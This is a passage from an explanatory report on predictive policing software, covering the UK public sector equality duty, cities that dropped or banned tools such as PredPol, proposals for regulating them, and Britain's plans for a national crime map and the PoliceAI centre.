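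The Act also requires public bodies to give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. This public sector equality duty applies before a force adopts a policy and for as long as the policy lasts. The Court of Appeal explained how the duty applies to police software in a 2020 case that Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, brought against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but said it did not excuse the force. They ruled that the force had breached the duty, although they had no clear evidence that the software was biased.

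By the same reasoning, a force that buys a crime map should find out who lives in the marked areas and whether officers search people differently there. It could not rely only on a vendor's assurance that the software has no data on race. But the duty concerns how a force decides, so a force could measure a large racial gap, consider it seriously and still keep the map. Opponents would then have to prove indirect discrimination.

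### Who stopped, and why

Many of the decisions to give up the software had little to do with race. The table gives six of them.

| Place | Year | Decision | Reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, California | 2018 | Dropped PredPol | Mixed results |
| Kent, England | 2018 | Dropped PredPol | Police could not easily show that it reduced crime |
| Los Angeles | 2020 | Dropped PredPol | Budget cuts during the pandemic |
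| Santa Cruz, California | 2020 | Banned predictive policing | Racial bias and damage to trust |
| New Orleans | 2020 | Banned predictive policing | Civil-liberties campaign against police surveillance |
| Oakland, California | 2021 | Banned predictive policing | Racial bias and civil liberties |

Kent's police had used PredPol for about five years, including during the company's own field test there. A senior officer said that it had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but that it was harder to show that it had reduced crime. Trials elsewhere had similar results.

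In April 2020 the Los Angeles police chief, Michel Moore, said he was ending the programme because the department could no longer afford it. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software for years, regarded the decision as a victory, but Moore did not accept that its criticism was the reason. The same year the department introduced a strategy called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, and the campaigners argued that it kept much of the old approach under a new name.

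Santa Cruz was one of the first cities to use PredPol and, in June 2020, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. Its police chief, Andy Mills, had already suspended the software in 2017, and said that it tended to put officers in conflict with residents instead of helping them work together. The city council can still approve a system if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the system protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. Few current products could meet that standard, because they have had so little independent testing.

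The effect of a ban depends on how the city defines predictive policing. Oakland prohibits software that forecasts where or when the risk of crime is high, but its ordinance exempts programs that only chart or map past crimes, such as heat maps. Oakland's police therefore could not use PredPol's model, but they could make a density map of last year's burglaries and patrol the areas with the most. In the Baltimore simulation, maps of that kind usually had larger racial gaps than PredPol's model, so a city that bans only forecasts may still have most of the effects it was worried about.

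Santa Cruz and Oakland also gave up little by banning the software, since neither was using it by then. A ban would be a harder choice for a city whose police get forecasts as part of a larger package, as ResourceRouter's customers may.

Recent state laws on police AI have dealt with uses other than choosing where to patrol. In 2025, Utah and California both passed laws requiring officers to disclose when they use AI to write police reports.

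Several speakers at the National Academies workshop favoured regulation over a ban or unrestricted sales. Weisburd and Jens Ludwig, an economist at the University of Chicago, called for a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the evidence for medicines before doctors can prescribe them. Joh made the same comparison. Ferguson proposed that communities approve place-based software democratically, with clear rules set in advance and audits afterwards. He would also exclude crimes that police discover themselves and minor public-order offences.

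These proposals would address different problems. A regulator could find out whether a product works, but residents might reject a product that works if they would rather have street lighting. Applying Ferguson's point about discovered crimes would weaken the feedback loop whether a regulator or residents made the decision.

### Britain's plan for a national map

While American cities were dropping these products, the British government announced a competition in August 2025 to create its own interactive crime map of England and Wales, which would predict where knife crime and other violence were likely and detect early signs of antisocial behaviour. The government set aside an initial £4 million, with prototypes due by April 2026 and a full system by 2030.

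The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. Unlike PredPol's map, it might mark a street because of who lives there, even if nobody has reported a crime on it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind Britain, the map would probably still count as place-based if it showed only places, though the street's residents would have reason to see it as profiling of people.

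The government launched PoliceAI on 15 June 2026 as a national centre to develop, pilot and scale up AI for police in England and Wales. Walker-Smith's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported that the main advertised benefit was less desk time for officers. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reported that forces also plan to share far more intelligence with one another, and are developing tools with the US software company Palantir to analyse sensitive data. Shared data could make a national map more complete, but it could also spread one force's recording errors to the others.

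Under the government's plans for police reform, a new National Police Service would buy technology centrally to save money and deploy it faster. This could make crime maps easier to test, because a national body could run a trial across many forces, whereas Philadelphia's 20 districts were too few for a reliable result. But it could also make mistakes harder to undo, because a force that relied on a national map might not be able to decide for itself, as Kent did with PredPol, that the map was not worth the money.

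On 25 November 2026 the Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, opened an inquiry into these plans. Its announcement, *New inquiry* (2026), covers whether police use technology effectively, whether central buying will help, and what governance would keep the use of technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, warned that the promised benefits of innovation are often hard to achieve and that mistakes can be very expensive. The announcement discusses facial recognition, software that sorts non-emergency calls, and automatic transcription, but it does not mention crime forecasting or the national map. People who want the committee to examine the map have until 3 February 2027 to send written evidence.
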